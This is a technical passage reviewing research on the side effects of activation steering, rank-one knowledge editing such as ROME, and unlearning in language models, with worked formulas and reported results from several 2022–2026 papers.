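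Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured the side effects one by one. They studied 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, asking for clarification and refusing risky requests, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each behaviour they computed a difference-of-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept a direction only if adding it reliably changed the behaviour it was computed for, which left 52 directions for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

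To fill a row of the table, they first found the widest range of doses at which the model still wrote coherent text. They then steered the model at five doses in this range, taking four answers to each of 96 prompts at each dose. Another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores against dose. Each cell shows the average slope over the prompts, multiplied by the width of the dose range.

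Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on another in 33% to 50% of pairs, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt the tables from two separate halves of the prompts, the entries from the two halves correlated at 0.73 to 0.86.

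Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal dose. This check covered six cells, which is few given how much random directions affected OLMo. But 0.007 is far below the smallest change the design could detect in a single cell, about 0.10, so random disturbance is unlikely to explain the results.

The size of an effect depended more on which behaviour was measured than on which was steered. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, compared with 5% to 15% for the steered behaviour alone. Some behaviours shift whichever behaviour the researcher steers, so a large effect suggests a link between two behaviours only if it stands out from the other effects on the same measured behaviour.

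### When a shared style looks like a shared concept

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each table. Every row contains roughly the same list of changes, multiplied by a number that depends on the steered behaviour. The pattern either raises initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching and lowers punchiness and minimal answers, or does the reverse. Ong and colleagues call this a trade-off between elaboration and terseness.

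The researchers tested whether the scoring had created the pattern. In answers from the unsteered models, the strongest pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation, so the 67 scores don't move together by default. The pattern also remained after the researchers corrected the scores for the length of each answer. But the more a steered behaviour lengthened the answers, the more strongly it tended to drive the pattern, with a correlation of about 0.93.

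Steering can make unrelated behaviours look related. Suppose that steering towards clear policy explanations and steering towards solving customers' problems both produce fuller answers, which have more room for examples and suggestions. The two behaviours would then have similar rows in a table of side effects, and a researcher using the table to infer how the model represents concepts would conclude that policies and customer service are closely related.

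The two steering directions might both contain a component for elaboration, in which case the behaviours would share a feature of style, not of subject matter. Alternatively, the similarity might arise as the model writes. Ong and colleagues added the direction at every word, so an answer that starts expansively gives the model a longer and more detailed text to continue, and small differences can build up without any shared direction. Scores for finished answers can't distinguish between these explanations, but measuring the effect on a single next-word prediction would rule out the build-up.

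Subtracting the elaboration pattern left roughly half of the significant effects mostly intact, and over 80% of them kept their sign. The effects that remained are better evidence of links between particular behaviours. On the two Gemma models, they include most of the effects on safety-related behaviours such as refusal, but on Qwen2.5 7B the elaboration pattern accounted for a large share of those effects too.

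### Why similar directions don't have similar effects

If collateral damage reflects how a model's concepts are arranged geometrically, the angle between two steering directions should predict how much steering along one changes the behaviour the other targets. Ong and colleagues tested this by fitting a line from cosine similarity to the table entries, then predicting the entries for behaviours they had left out. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation. The best of several refinements reached 23%, but none was best on all three models. For example, removing the component the steering directions share raised the figure from 1% to 23% on Gemma 3 12B but lowered it from 19% to 3% on Qwen2.5 7B. A researcher would therefore have to measure the side effects to know which version to use.

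Steering a model towards one behaviour can increase a second, even when steering towards the second reduces the first. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% showed this pattern, and most still did when Ong and colleagues retested them.

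A symmetric measure of similarity, such as cosine, has the same value for A with B as for B with A, so it makes the same prediction for both cells. If one cell is positive and the other negative, at least one prediction has the wrong sign.

Even a linear model can produce opposite signs if it reads a behaviour along a different direction from the one that steers it. Suppose A's steering direction is (1, 0) but its readout direction is (1, −1), while B's steering and readout directions are both (0.6, 0.8). Adding A raises the reading of B by 0.6, but adding B changes the reading of A by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, even though the cosine between the two steering directions is 0.6 in both cases. A linear model that read every behaviour along its steering direction could not produce opposite signs, so these pairs are evidence that readouts differ from steering directions or that later layers respond non-linearly.

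Asymmetry can't fully explain why the cosine explains so little, though. According to Ong and colleagues' figures, differences between mirror-image cells make up roughly 40% of the squared size of the tables, and some of that is noise. A perfect symmetric measure could therefore still explain around 60%, far more than any version of the cosine did.

Similarity between directions predicts much better when researchers only read from a model than when they steer it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested how well a probe for truthfulness trained on one kind of text works on another. A version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary explained 98% of the differences in performance, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two probes that give similar scores on the same activations will classify them similarly, but the effect of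 steering also depends on what later layers do with the added direction.

### Forecasting the side effects

Ong and colleagues' own forecast takes the later layers into account. On ordinary, unsteered text, they recorded activations at the layer where they would add the direction and at another layer four or five steps later. From these they learned a matrix *W* that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. They also trained a linear probe *r*ⱼ at the later layer to predict the score for each behaviour *j*. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is

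*r*ⱼ·(*Wv*ᵢ)

The matrix carries the steering direction *v*ᵢ forward, and the probe measures its effect on *j*. Swapping *i* and *j* gives a different number, so the forecasts for the two cells can have opposite signs.

For each newly steered behaviour, the predicted ranking of side effects was compared with the measured one. The average correlation was 0.35 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. In the tenth of cells with the largest predicted effects, the predicted sign was correct 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

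However, cosine similarity predicted the sign of an effect almost as well as the forecast did. Among the tenth of cells where it predicted the largest effects, it got the sign right in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases on the three models, compared with 68%, 78% and 71% for the forecast, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. High similarity between directions is therefore some evidence of how one behaviour will affect another, but low similarity is not evidence of safety. People often check that a new steering direction has a low cosine with the refusal direction, but a higher cosine did not go with a larger measured effect on refusal in any of the three models.

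Most of the forecast's remaining error came from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced the predicted activation change with the real one, the forecast improved only slightly. When they instead fitted each readout to the measured effects of steering other behaviours, the correlation for a newly steered behaviour rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. This again suggests that a probe's direction can differ from the model's own readout. Researchers can therefore estimate readouts from interventions if they have already measured much of the table.

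### Does the order matter?

Researchers can also apply two interventions together and test whether the order changes the result. If the two directions work through separate parts of the model, the order should make little difference. Within one layer, the test gives no new information, because two steering vectors have the same sum in either order, and two ablations give the same result in either order exactly when their directions are parallel or at right angles, which the cosine already shows.

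In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) tested two directions in Qwen2.5 7B. One tracked whether a moral question appealed to a rule or to consequences, and the other tracked whether the right answer was "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Shi added the first direction at layer 5 and the second at layer 10, then swapped their layers. The model's preference for "acceptable", measured on a logarithmic scale, differed by an average of 0.719 between the two orders, compared with 0.915 for 100 pairs of random directions.

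Shi gives a probability below 0.0001 that this gap arose by chance and takes the gap as a sign of independent pathways. But the result fell at the 8th percentile of the hundred random pairs, so about eight of them depended on order even less, which makes the result weak evidence for independent pathways.

The test also can't distinguish an interaction between the two interventions from a difference between layers. A direction may have a stronger effect at layer 5 than at layer 10, and swapping would then change the output even if the interventions never interacted. Comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, at the same layers, would isolate the interaction.

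Ablating either of the same two directions had almost no selective effect, even though adding the rule-or-consequence direction shifted the model's judgements by more than twice as much as two random directions did. Shi suggests that the model stores the information redundantly, so other parts can make up for the loss. A damage table for these directions would therefore show strong effects if it were built by steering, but almost none if it were built by ablation.

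## Editing single facts and following the consequences

An edit targets a single fact, such as a person's citizenship, whereas ablation and steering act on a concept wherever it appears. For one widely used type of edit, a short formula gives the share of the change that spreads to any other fact, so a researcher can predict some of the edit's wider effects before making it.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

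Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, the MLP, which works on one token at a time. The last step of the MLP multiplies a vector *k* by a matrix of weights *W*. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats this step as a lookup. The vector *k* is a key that identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle. The output *Wk* is a value that holds the information retrieved about that subject, including its location in Seattle.

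Their editing method, ROME, can move the Space Needle to Paris in three steps. It first computes the key *k*ₑ at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over 50 short random openings. It then searches for a new value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it alters *W* so that this key returns *v*\*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. The solution is

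*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*ₑ) / (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)

The matrix *C* is the covariance matrix of the keys (without subtracting their average), and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The edit is rank-one because, for any key, the added term contributes only a multiple of the vector Λ.

### How much of an edit reaches another fact

Take a second fact with key *k*ⱼ. The edit changes its value by Λ(*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ⱼ). Substituting Λ turns this into *p*(*v*\* − *Wk*ₑ), where

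*p* = *k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ⱼ / *k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ

The second fact therefore receives a fraction *p* of the change the edit made to its target. For the edited key itself, *p* is 1.

Suppose keys have only two entries and *C* = diag(100, 1), so the first entry is typically ten times as large as the second. The edited key is (10, 1). Multiplying it by *C*⁻¹ gives (0.1, 1), and the denominator of *p* is 0.1 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 2.

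| Other key | Cosine with the edited key | Calculation of *p* | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −1) | 0.98 | (0.1 × 10 − 1 × 1) / 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.10 | (0.1 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 2 | 0.5 |

The key that points almost the same way as the edited one receives none of the change, and the key almost at right angles to it receives half. This is because large first entries are common among keys, so sharing one counts for little. Whitening shows this by rescaling the keys so that they vary equally in every direction. Here it divides the first entry by 10, which turns the edited key into (1, 1) and the other two into (1, −1) and (0, 1). The first is now at right angles to the edited key, and the second is at 45 degrees to it.

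The damage from this kind of edit depends on overlap after whitening, not on the raw angle. LEACE made a similar correction when it measured a concept along Σ⁻¹*δ*. In the simplest case of ablation, the square root of the damage gives a cosine, but here it would give the wrong cosine for both keys in the table.

The leak also depends on which fact the researcher edits. When the researcher edits (0, 1), the whole change leaks into (10, 1), but only half leaks in the other direction, because the denominator contains only the edited key. Two facts at different levels of a hierarchy could damage each other unequally just because their whitened keys differ in length.

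Other facts about the same subject are a special case. *SUIT* (2025) describes the key in this family of editors as encoding the entity, and the value as encoding the relation and the answer. When a prompt begins with "The Space Needle", the key at the end of that name is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the city or the height. So *p* is 1 for both, and an edit to the city preserves the height only if later layers ignore the change in the value when the prompt is about height.

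### Overlap in real models

In *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), Hu, Cao and colleagues derived this formula and measured *p* in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. In each layer they compared 128 subjects with one another. Most values were close to zero, and they averaged about zero, but a few were large. In the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, the distribution's peak at zero tended to be sharper in larger models.

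Hu and colleagues were trying to explain why a model becomes unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits with ROME or related methods. Each edit also affects every other fact, and these effects accumulate. They concluded that superposition is the "fundamental reason" for the failure. In their view, larger models have less superposition.

The formula establishes that overlapping keys cause leaks, but the inference from overlap to superposition is weaker. Whitening alone produces part of the pattern. Averaged over the keys behind *C*, *p*² equals 1/(*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ), whose denominator averages *m*, the number of entries in a key. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, has keys with 16,384 entries, so a typical leak is about 1/128, or less than 1%, however the model arranges its facts. Larger models usually have longer keys, which would shrink the typical leak anyway. Hu and colleagues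 measured the sharpness of the peak by kurtosis, which rises when a few values are extreme compared with the rest but would not change if every overlap halved.

Large overlaps are rare, but in the first layer of four models, *p* between Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. Editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French also changed Bukovsky's to French. Hu and colleagues attribute this to related knowledge, since both men were native Russian speakers. They also found a *p* of 1.00 in GPT-J between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1".

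Spelling is a simpler explanation. Both product names end in "1" and both surnames end in "kovsky", so each pair probably shares its last token. In GPT-J, attention runs alongside the MLP instead of before it, so the first layer's MLP receives only the current token. Any two names with the same last token therefore have identical keys in that layer, whatever they refer to. The damage to Bukovsky may show only that the first layer's MLP receives the same input for both surnames. Checking whether the overlap persists in later layers would separate the two explanations.

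The breakdown also has competing explanations. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) shows mathematically that updates can share an average direction, along which even unrelated edits interfere systematically, whereas many leaks would cancel if their signs were random. It also shows that subtracting the average removes this interference. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the breakdown to damage to the dominant directions of the weight matrices. Under either explanation, the harm from a long series of edits is weak evidence of which facts overlap, so a researcher filling in a damage table should make each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

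### Consequences that ought to follow

If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the currency of his country of citizenship should become the Syrian pound, but his birthplace should stay the same. RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, has six kinds of test question, four about facts that should change and two about facts that should stay the same.

Researchers can disagree about which answers an edit should change. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) expect a model edited to change DiCaprio's citizenship to answer that he speaks Arabic. But people can change citizenship without changing language, so a model that still answers "English" hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Researchers need to decide which answers are correct before they see the results, or they can count the same change as damage or as good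 reasoning.

Qin and colleagues tried to predict which facts would follow an edit. A fact's gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how much a small increase in that weight would raise the probability of the fact's answer. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine between the gradients of two facts. The idea is that if the same weights support both facts, changing those weights should move both. (The same reasoning applies to unlearning, which also alters weights.)

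The GradSim experiments used GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with two editors, ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers. For facts that ought to change, the correlation between GradSim and the success of the update reached 0.85. The points formed two clusters, probably successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of the correlation may reflect that split rather than a steady relationship. For facts that ought to stay the same, there was no significant correlation, so GradSim did not predict the damage from an edit.

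Qin and colleagues also found that the edited models tended to repeat the new answer where it didn't belong. The models answered "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks, and they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". A possible explanation, based on the leakage formula, is that both prompts share DiCaprio's key, so both receive a change that the editor designed to produce the word "Syria". If researchers recorded only the drop in accuracy, this would look like lost knowledge of languages, so they also need to record the wrong answers to see that the new answer had spread.

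### Predicting the damage

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, had more success with damage. They compared the model's activations at the last token of each subject, taken from a single middle layer before any edit. For each of three models they chose 1,000 pairs of facts, one to edit and one to watch, and measured how far five editors shifted the model's output for the watched fact. The rank correlation between cosine similarity and the shift was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. (A layer-by-layer analysis in the same paper gives 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3, the largest of the three, where the main comparison gives 0.80 to 0.88.)

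This supports the idea that edits do more damage where representations are similar, even when the facts come from unrelated subjects. But the correlations probably overstate how well cosine similarity would predict damage between randomly chosen facts, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effect sizes. In a random sample, most effects would be small and harder to rank. The researchers also describe their evidence as correlational, since they didn't change the similarity of two facts and see whether the damage changed.

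Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both the wanted and unwanted changes that five editing methods caused in GPT-J. On average, the model updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but its answers went from right to wrong on 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

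Greater similarity between keys was associated with more damage. Wanted changes succeeded most often when the keys were moderately similar. Strong similarity could reduce success when the two facts needed different new answers, perhaps because a neighbour with a nearly identical key receives nearly the whole change, including the pull towards the wrong answer. Greater gradient similarity was associated with more wanted changes for most editors and was less strongly linked to damage, much as Qin and colleagues had found. The clearest sign of trouble was a dense cluster of keys among the facts that should have stayed the same.

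Huang and colleagues call these patterns correlational too, because they studied existing neighbourhoods of facts. They also measured similarity by the ordinary cosine between keys, which can differ greatly from the whitened overlap that controls the leak. The curve might bend differently if they had plotted it against *p*.

The damage measured also depends on which bystander facts the researcher tests. AlphaEdit, an editor designed to leave existing knowledge alone, damaged 71% of the facts that should have stayed the same in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. In Zhiyun Shi's *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), it left 93% to 99% of the bystander facts unchanged. The two experiments used different models and different bystanders. Shi's bystanders included other subjects with the same relation, such as other people's citizenships, while Huang and colleagues also had in mind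 facts about the same subject, such as a player's nationality after an edit to the player's team. One would expect an editor that finds facts by their subject to do more damage to facts about the same subject. A damage table built with such an editor would tend to group facts by subject, even if the model itself grouped them differently.

### When an implied fact fails to update

An edited model may say that Lena Hart, an invented person, is now a citizen of Japan, but still name her old country's head of state when asked who leads her country of citizenship. One possible explanation is that the model stores the two facts separately, but there are at least three others.

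An edited model may fail a question that combines two facts because it couldn't combine them before the edit. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes models that answer each single question correctly but fail the combined one. In Shi's experiments, three unedited models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered only 51% to 54% of such two-step questions correctly when they had to answer without writing out the steps. These scores are the baseline for judging an edited model.

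The edit may also be in the wrong layer. To answer a two-step question, a model usually has to identify the country before it can look up the leader. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ROME to edit GPT-J at different depths. Editing the first fact in the chain gave 28.3% accuracy on the combined question at layer 5 and 3.3% at layer 20. Editing the second fact showed the reverse pattern, with 3.9% at layer 5 and 10.0% at layer 20. The drop for the first fact is partly because late edits often failed even on rewordings of the original question. The reversal for the second fact is better evidence that timing matters. It also fits *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which found that in GPT-2 Large the MLPs of layers 0 to 10 matter for retrieving single facts, while those around layers 17 to 22 may help to combine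 them.

He and colleagues then wrote the same fact into six layers at once. Average accuracy on combined questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, but a score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged fell from 76.3 to 17.0. Editing can improve accuracy on implied facts while doing far more collateral damage, so researchers can't treat the two as a single measure of how closely facts are connected.

After ordinary fine-tuning on a new fact, the models gave the new answer to the direct question 97% to 100% of the time, but answered only 30% of the combined questions correctly. Shi attributes this gap to the form in which the edit stores the new fact. Shi examined the activations at the end of the phrase that stands for the intermediate answer, such as "the country she is a citizen of". In Qwen2.5 7B, at the layer where the second step finishes using this phrase, the activation was closer to the new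 country than to the old one in only 38% of cases, up from 23% before the edit.

Shi then replaced the activation at that point with the one the original model produces for the new country's name in a neutral sentence. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. Inserting the activation for an unrelated name gave at most 20%. So the second step still worked, but fine-tuning hadn't supplied the representation it uses. When Shi added a training term that pulled the phrase's activation towards that representation, accuracy on the combined questions reached 71%, compared with 54% for the unedited model on its original facts.

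The choice of editor also changes the result. For the same model and questions, AlphaEdit reached 53%, although it doesn't target the phrase. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) put the new fact in the prompt with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, instead of changing the weights. On one benchmark, GPT-J's accuracy was 82% with this prompt, compared with 18% after a ROME edit. Writing out the steps makes the task easier, so the gap isn't due only to the choice of editor. On RippleEdits, the prompt did no better than ROME. Still, the benchmark result shows that the model could use many of the facts that a weight edit had left unconnected to the new one.

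When an implied fact fails to update, then, it usually means that the edit didn't reach the representation that the next step uses. This is the editing version of the gap between writing and readout directions. A failed update is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the two facts separately. A successful update is more informative, unless the right answer is the word that the edit trained the model to produce. Fine-tuned models got 81% to 89% of the combined questions right in that case, but repeating the trained word doesn't require any link between facts.

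### Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

ROME grew out of an attempt to find where models store facts. In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject's name with random noise so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored one internal activation at a time to see which ones recovered it. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the middle-layer MLP activations at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect. Edits to those layers succeeded, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

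Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts how well edits work there. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly worse for facts with stronger traces (a correlation of −0.13). Layer choice explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Across several kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation.

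Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any of the middle layers could hold a fact equally well. Hase and colleagues added the finding that a successful edit gives almost no evidence of which layer holds the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make a similar case about behaviour. An earlier method used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (small units that carry information between tokens) in Alpaca 7B, and made the model more truthful by steering them. Steering 16 random heads the same way did much less, so the chosen heads seemed to matter more for truthfulness. Wang and Veitch then used training to search for the best possible intervention at each set of heads. With these interventions,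 random sets often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across the model. They also tried 24 heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, although none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

Given these results, if an edit at layer 6 damages a second fact, a researcher can't conclude that layer 6 stored either fact. The edit may have created a new route to an answer that the model previously reached another way.

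But using side effects to study a model's representations doesn't require knowing where the old fact was stored. Both keys in *p* come from the unedited model, so the leak reflects how similarly that model represents the two subjects at the chosen layer, even if the edit adds something new. The pattern of damage is also freer to reflect the model because nobody searches for a particular pattern. In contrast, Wang and Veitch looked for interventions that produced truthful answers, and ROME looks for a value that produces the new fact, so success is likely wherever the search has enough freedom.

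Editing methods partly constrain the collateral damage because they are designed to keep it small. ROME uses *C* for this, and AlphaEdit goes further by restricting its update so that the outputs for a sample of existing keys don't change. Protecting some facts in this way can hide real overlap between them and the target fact, as LEACE can for concepts.

A direct test would be to edit the same fact at several layers, with several editors, and compare which other facts are damaged. If the same ones are damaged every time, the overlap is probably a property of the model. If they are damaged only when one layer is edited, as could happen with two surnames that share an ending, the damage is evidence about that layer's keys and little else. Baser and colleagues come closest to this test, since one set of similarities predicted the damage from five editors, but all five alter MLP weights in much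 the same way and may share the same limitations.

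## Unlearning a body of knowledge and seeing what goes with it

Unlike an edit, unlearning doesn't supply a new answer. The simplest methods train the model to be worse at predicting the forget set. This takes many small steps, and each one can also change how the model handles everything else.

### How one step spreads

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that is high when the model's answers are wrong. The gradient *g* of the loss on one example gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient, while gradient ascent, the simplest way to unlearn, moves them along it. If θ is the list of all the weights, *i* is an example in the forget set and *η* is the size of the step, then

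θ′ = θ + *ηg*ᵢ

Any other example *j* has its own gradient, *g*ⱼ. When the weights change slightly, the loss on *j* changes by the dot product of *g*ⱼ with that change:

change in loss on *j* ≈ *g*ⱼ·(*ηg*ᵢ) = *η*(*g*ⱼ·*g*ᵢ)

The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of *η*, so a small step that raises the loss on one example changes the loss on another roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. If the gradients are at right angles, the loss on *j* stays almost the same, and if the dot product is negative, the loss on *j* falls.

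GradSim, the cosine similarity between two gradients, failed to predict the damage from ROME and MEMIT. That result doesn't count against the argument, because those editors don't change the weights by following a gradient.

In a layer that multiplies an input *k* by a matrix *W*, the inner product splits into two factors. For one token, the gradient for *W* is *dk*ᵀ, where the vector *d* records how the loss responds to each entry of the layer's output. The inner product of two such gradients is

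(*d*ⱼ·*d*ᵢ)(*k*ⱼ·*k*ᵢ)

So the step affects *j* only if the two inputs overlap and the two losses respond to the layer's output in overlapping ways. Similar activations alone are not enough, which is also true of ablation when the readouts differ.

This formula uses the inputs without the whitening that ROME applies. In the earlier example, a ROME edit to the key (10, 1) passed none of its change to (10, −1) and half to (0, 1). A gradient step on the same key, with the same *d* for all three, would pass about 98% of its effect to (10, −1) and 1% to (0, 1). A damage table would therefore show opposite patterns for the two methods. Since large first entries are common among the keys in that example, gradient ascent would also harm most of the other facts.

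The inner product is the same in both directions, so one unlearning step of a fixed size on *i* harms *j* as much as the same size step on *j* harms *i*. In practice, unlearning takes many steps, and researchers often stop once the target is gone, which may take longer for one concept than for another. That difference alone could explain why an unlearning table shows damage in only one direction.

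### Pushing activations off course

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model to move its activations for the forget set at one layer towards a chosen vector, usually a random one, while keeping those for the retain set where they were. It doesn't train the model to give wrong answers, but later layers can't retrieve the knowledge from the changed activations. The weights still change by gradient steps, but *g*ᵢ is now the gradient of the distance to the chosen vector, so the damage depends on that vector as well as on the examples.

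Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested how much the choice of vector matters when removing hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from the language model Zephyr 7B. They pushed the activations either along a random vector or along a direction from negative to positive sentiment, which they had found with a probe. Accuracy on a test of the hazardous knowledge fell similarly in both versions, from 54.4% to 25.4% with the random vector and to 26.5% with the sentiment vector. But the share of negative sentences that the model labelled correctly fell from 82.5% to 77.1% with the random vector and to 43.9% with the sentiment vector.

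In the second result, the link between hazardous biology and negative opinions came from the vector that the researchers chose. A researcher who saw only that result might instead conclude that the model stores the two together. Using a random vector avoids this kind of deliberate bias, but one random draw may not be enough, as with the random controls for ablation.

### What retraining would change anyway

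A model that unlearns part of its training data should change somewhat. A classifier trained with only half of the original couch photographs, for example, will be worse at recognising new couches. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, therefore compare the unlearned model with one they train from scratch on the remaining data. By this standard, damage is the part of the change that training without the deleted data would not have caused.

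They first work out the effect of gradient ascent in linear regression, where the model predicts *x*·θ for an input *x* and the loss is the square of the error *e*. Each step on the deleted example *i* multiplies its error by 1 + 2*η*‖*x*ᵢ‖², so the error grows exponentially. After *T* steps, the error on another example is

*e*ⱼ + *αe*ᵢ, with *α* = (*x*ⱼ·*x*ᵢ)((1 + 2*η*‖*x*ᵢ‖²)ᵀ − 1)/‖*x*ᵢ‖²

where the raised T is the number of steps. Squaring the error gives *e*ⱼ² + 2*αe*ⱼ*e*ᵢ + *α*²*e*ᵢ². The middle term is the first-order effect, and its sign depends on the two errors. In a large data set the two errors are almost uncorrelated, so this term averages out to nearly zero, and retraining without a single example makes almost no difference to the others. What remains is an excess loss of about *α*²*σ*², where *σ*² is the variance of the noise in the data. It is proportional to the square of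 the inner product *x*ⱼ·*x*ᵢ.

For example, take two inputs of length 1 with an inner product of 0.8, and set *η* to 0.05. Ten steps give an excess loss of 1.6*σ*². With an inner product of 0.4, the excess would be a quarter of that. Twenty steps with the original inner product would give 21*σ*², thirteen times as much as ten steps. The number of steps can therefore matter more than the size of the inner product.

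Neural networks show a similar pattern. Dolgova and Stich used two methods, gradient ascent and training on random labels, to remove the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. Under both methods, digits closer to 9 in the network's representation lost more accuracy relative to retraining, though the trend rests on only nine digits.

In a harder test, they deleted half of the couch photographs from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows how often each model then recognised the photographs.

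| Pictures | Retrained model | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted couches | 47.4% | 68.6% |
| Couches kept in the training data | 99.7% | 66.6% |
| New couches | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| New pictures of all classes | 72.1% | 69.6% |

Across all classes, the unlearned model looks close to the retrained one, but it lost 33 points on the couches it was supposed to keep and recognised them slightly less often than the ones it was supposed to forget. The retrained model recognised only 49.6% of new couches, and only 17.8% when Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the couches instead of half. Without the retrained model for comparison, a researcher might have counted losses on new couches as collateral damage.

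The damage also depended on what replaced the deleted knowledge. Dolgova and Stich trained a small second model on kept pictures that resembled the deleted ones. They used its predictions as new labels for the deleted couches, and also continued training on the kept pictures. Accuracy on the kept couches was then 97.4%, only about two points below retraining. Most of the damage was gone, even though the original network and the deleted pictures were the same, and so was the overlap.

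They also prove, for a simple classifier, that training on the whole retain set can make the unlearned model match the retrained model again on those examples while it remains wrong on new examples near the forget set. A researcher who fills in a damage table using examples from the retain set could therefore miss real overlap.

Retraining took about 26 minutes in the couch experiment, while gradient ascent took two seconds. Retraining a large language model is rarely practical, so studies of language models usually compare the unlearned model with the original. Their figures therefore include any change that removing the data would itself have caused.

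### Damage to nearby and distant topics

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately, then assessed the damage by measuring the model's perplexity on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the words of a text.

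Gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity to 5.20 times its earlier value on the forget sets, 3.80 times on the same topic and 2.42 times on other topics. The order was the same for two other unlearning methods and for a second model, Qwen2.5 7B. The other two methods raised perplexity on the forget sets much less, to between 1.05 and 1.65 times its earlier value.

The damage shrinks with distance from the forget sets, but much of it extends to other topics. On a logarithmic scale, the rise for other topics was more than half the rise for the forget sets. In a multiple-choice quiz on the same passages, accuracy fell by 9.3 points for the forget sets, 3.6 for the same topic and 2.9 for other topics. Only 0.7 points of the same-topic drop were specific to the topic, so a quiz would be a poor way to detect overlap in this experiment.

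Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning, using 80 features of the texts. The most informative feature was the distance between the centre of the forget set and the centre of the test set. For gradient ascent on Llama, predictions for new topics had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the measured damage when based only on the relation between the two centres, and 0.54 when based on all the features. The absolute figures are uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives correlations of up to 0.93 for the full set of features. The other features included passage length, which has nothing to do with how a model arranges concepts.

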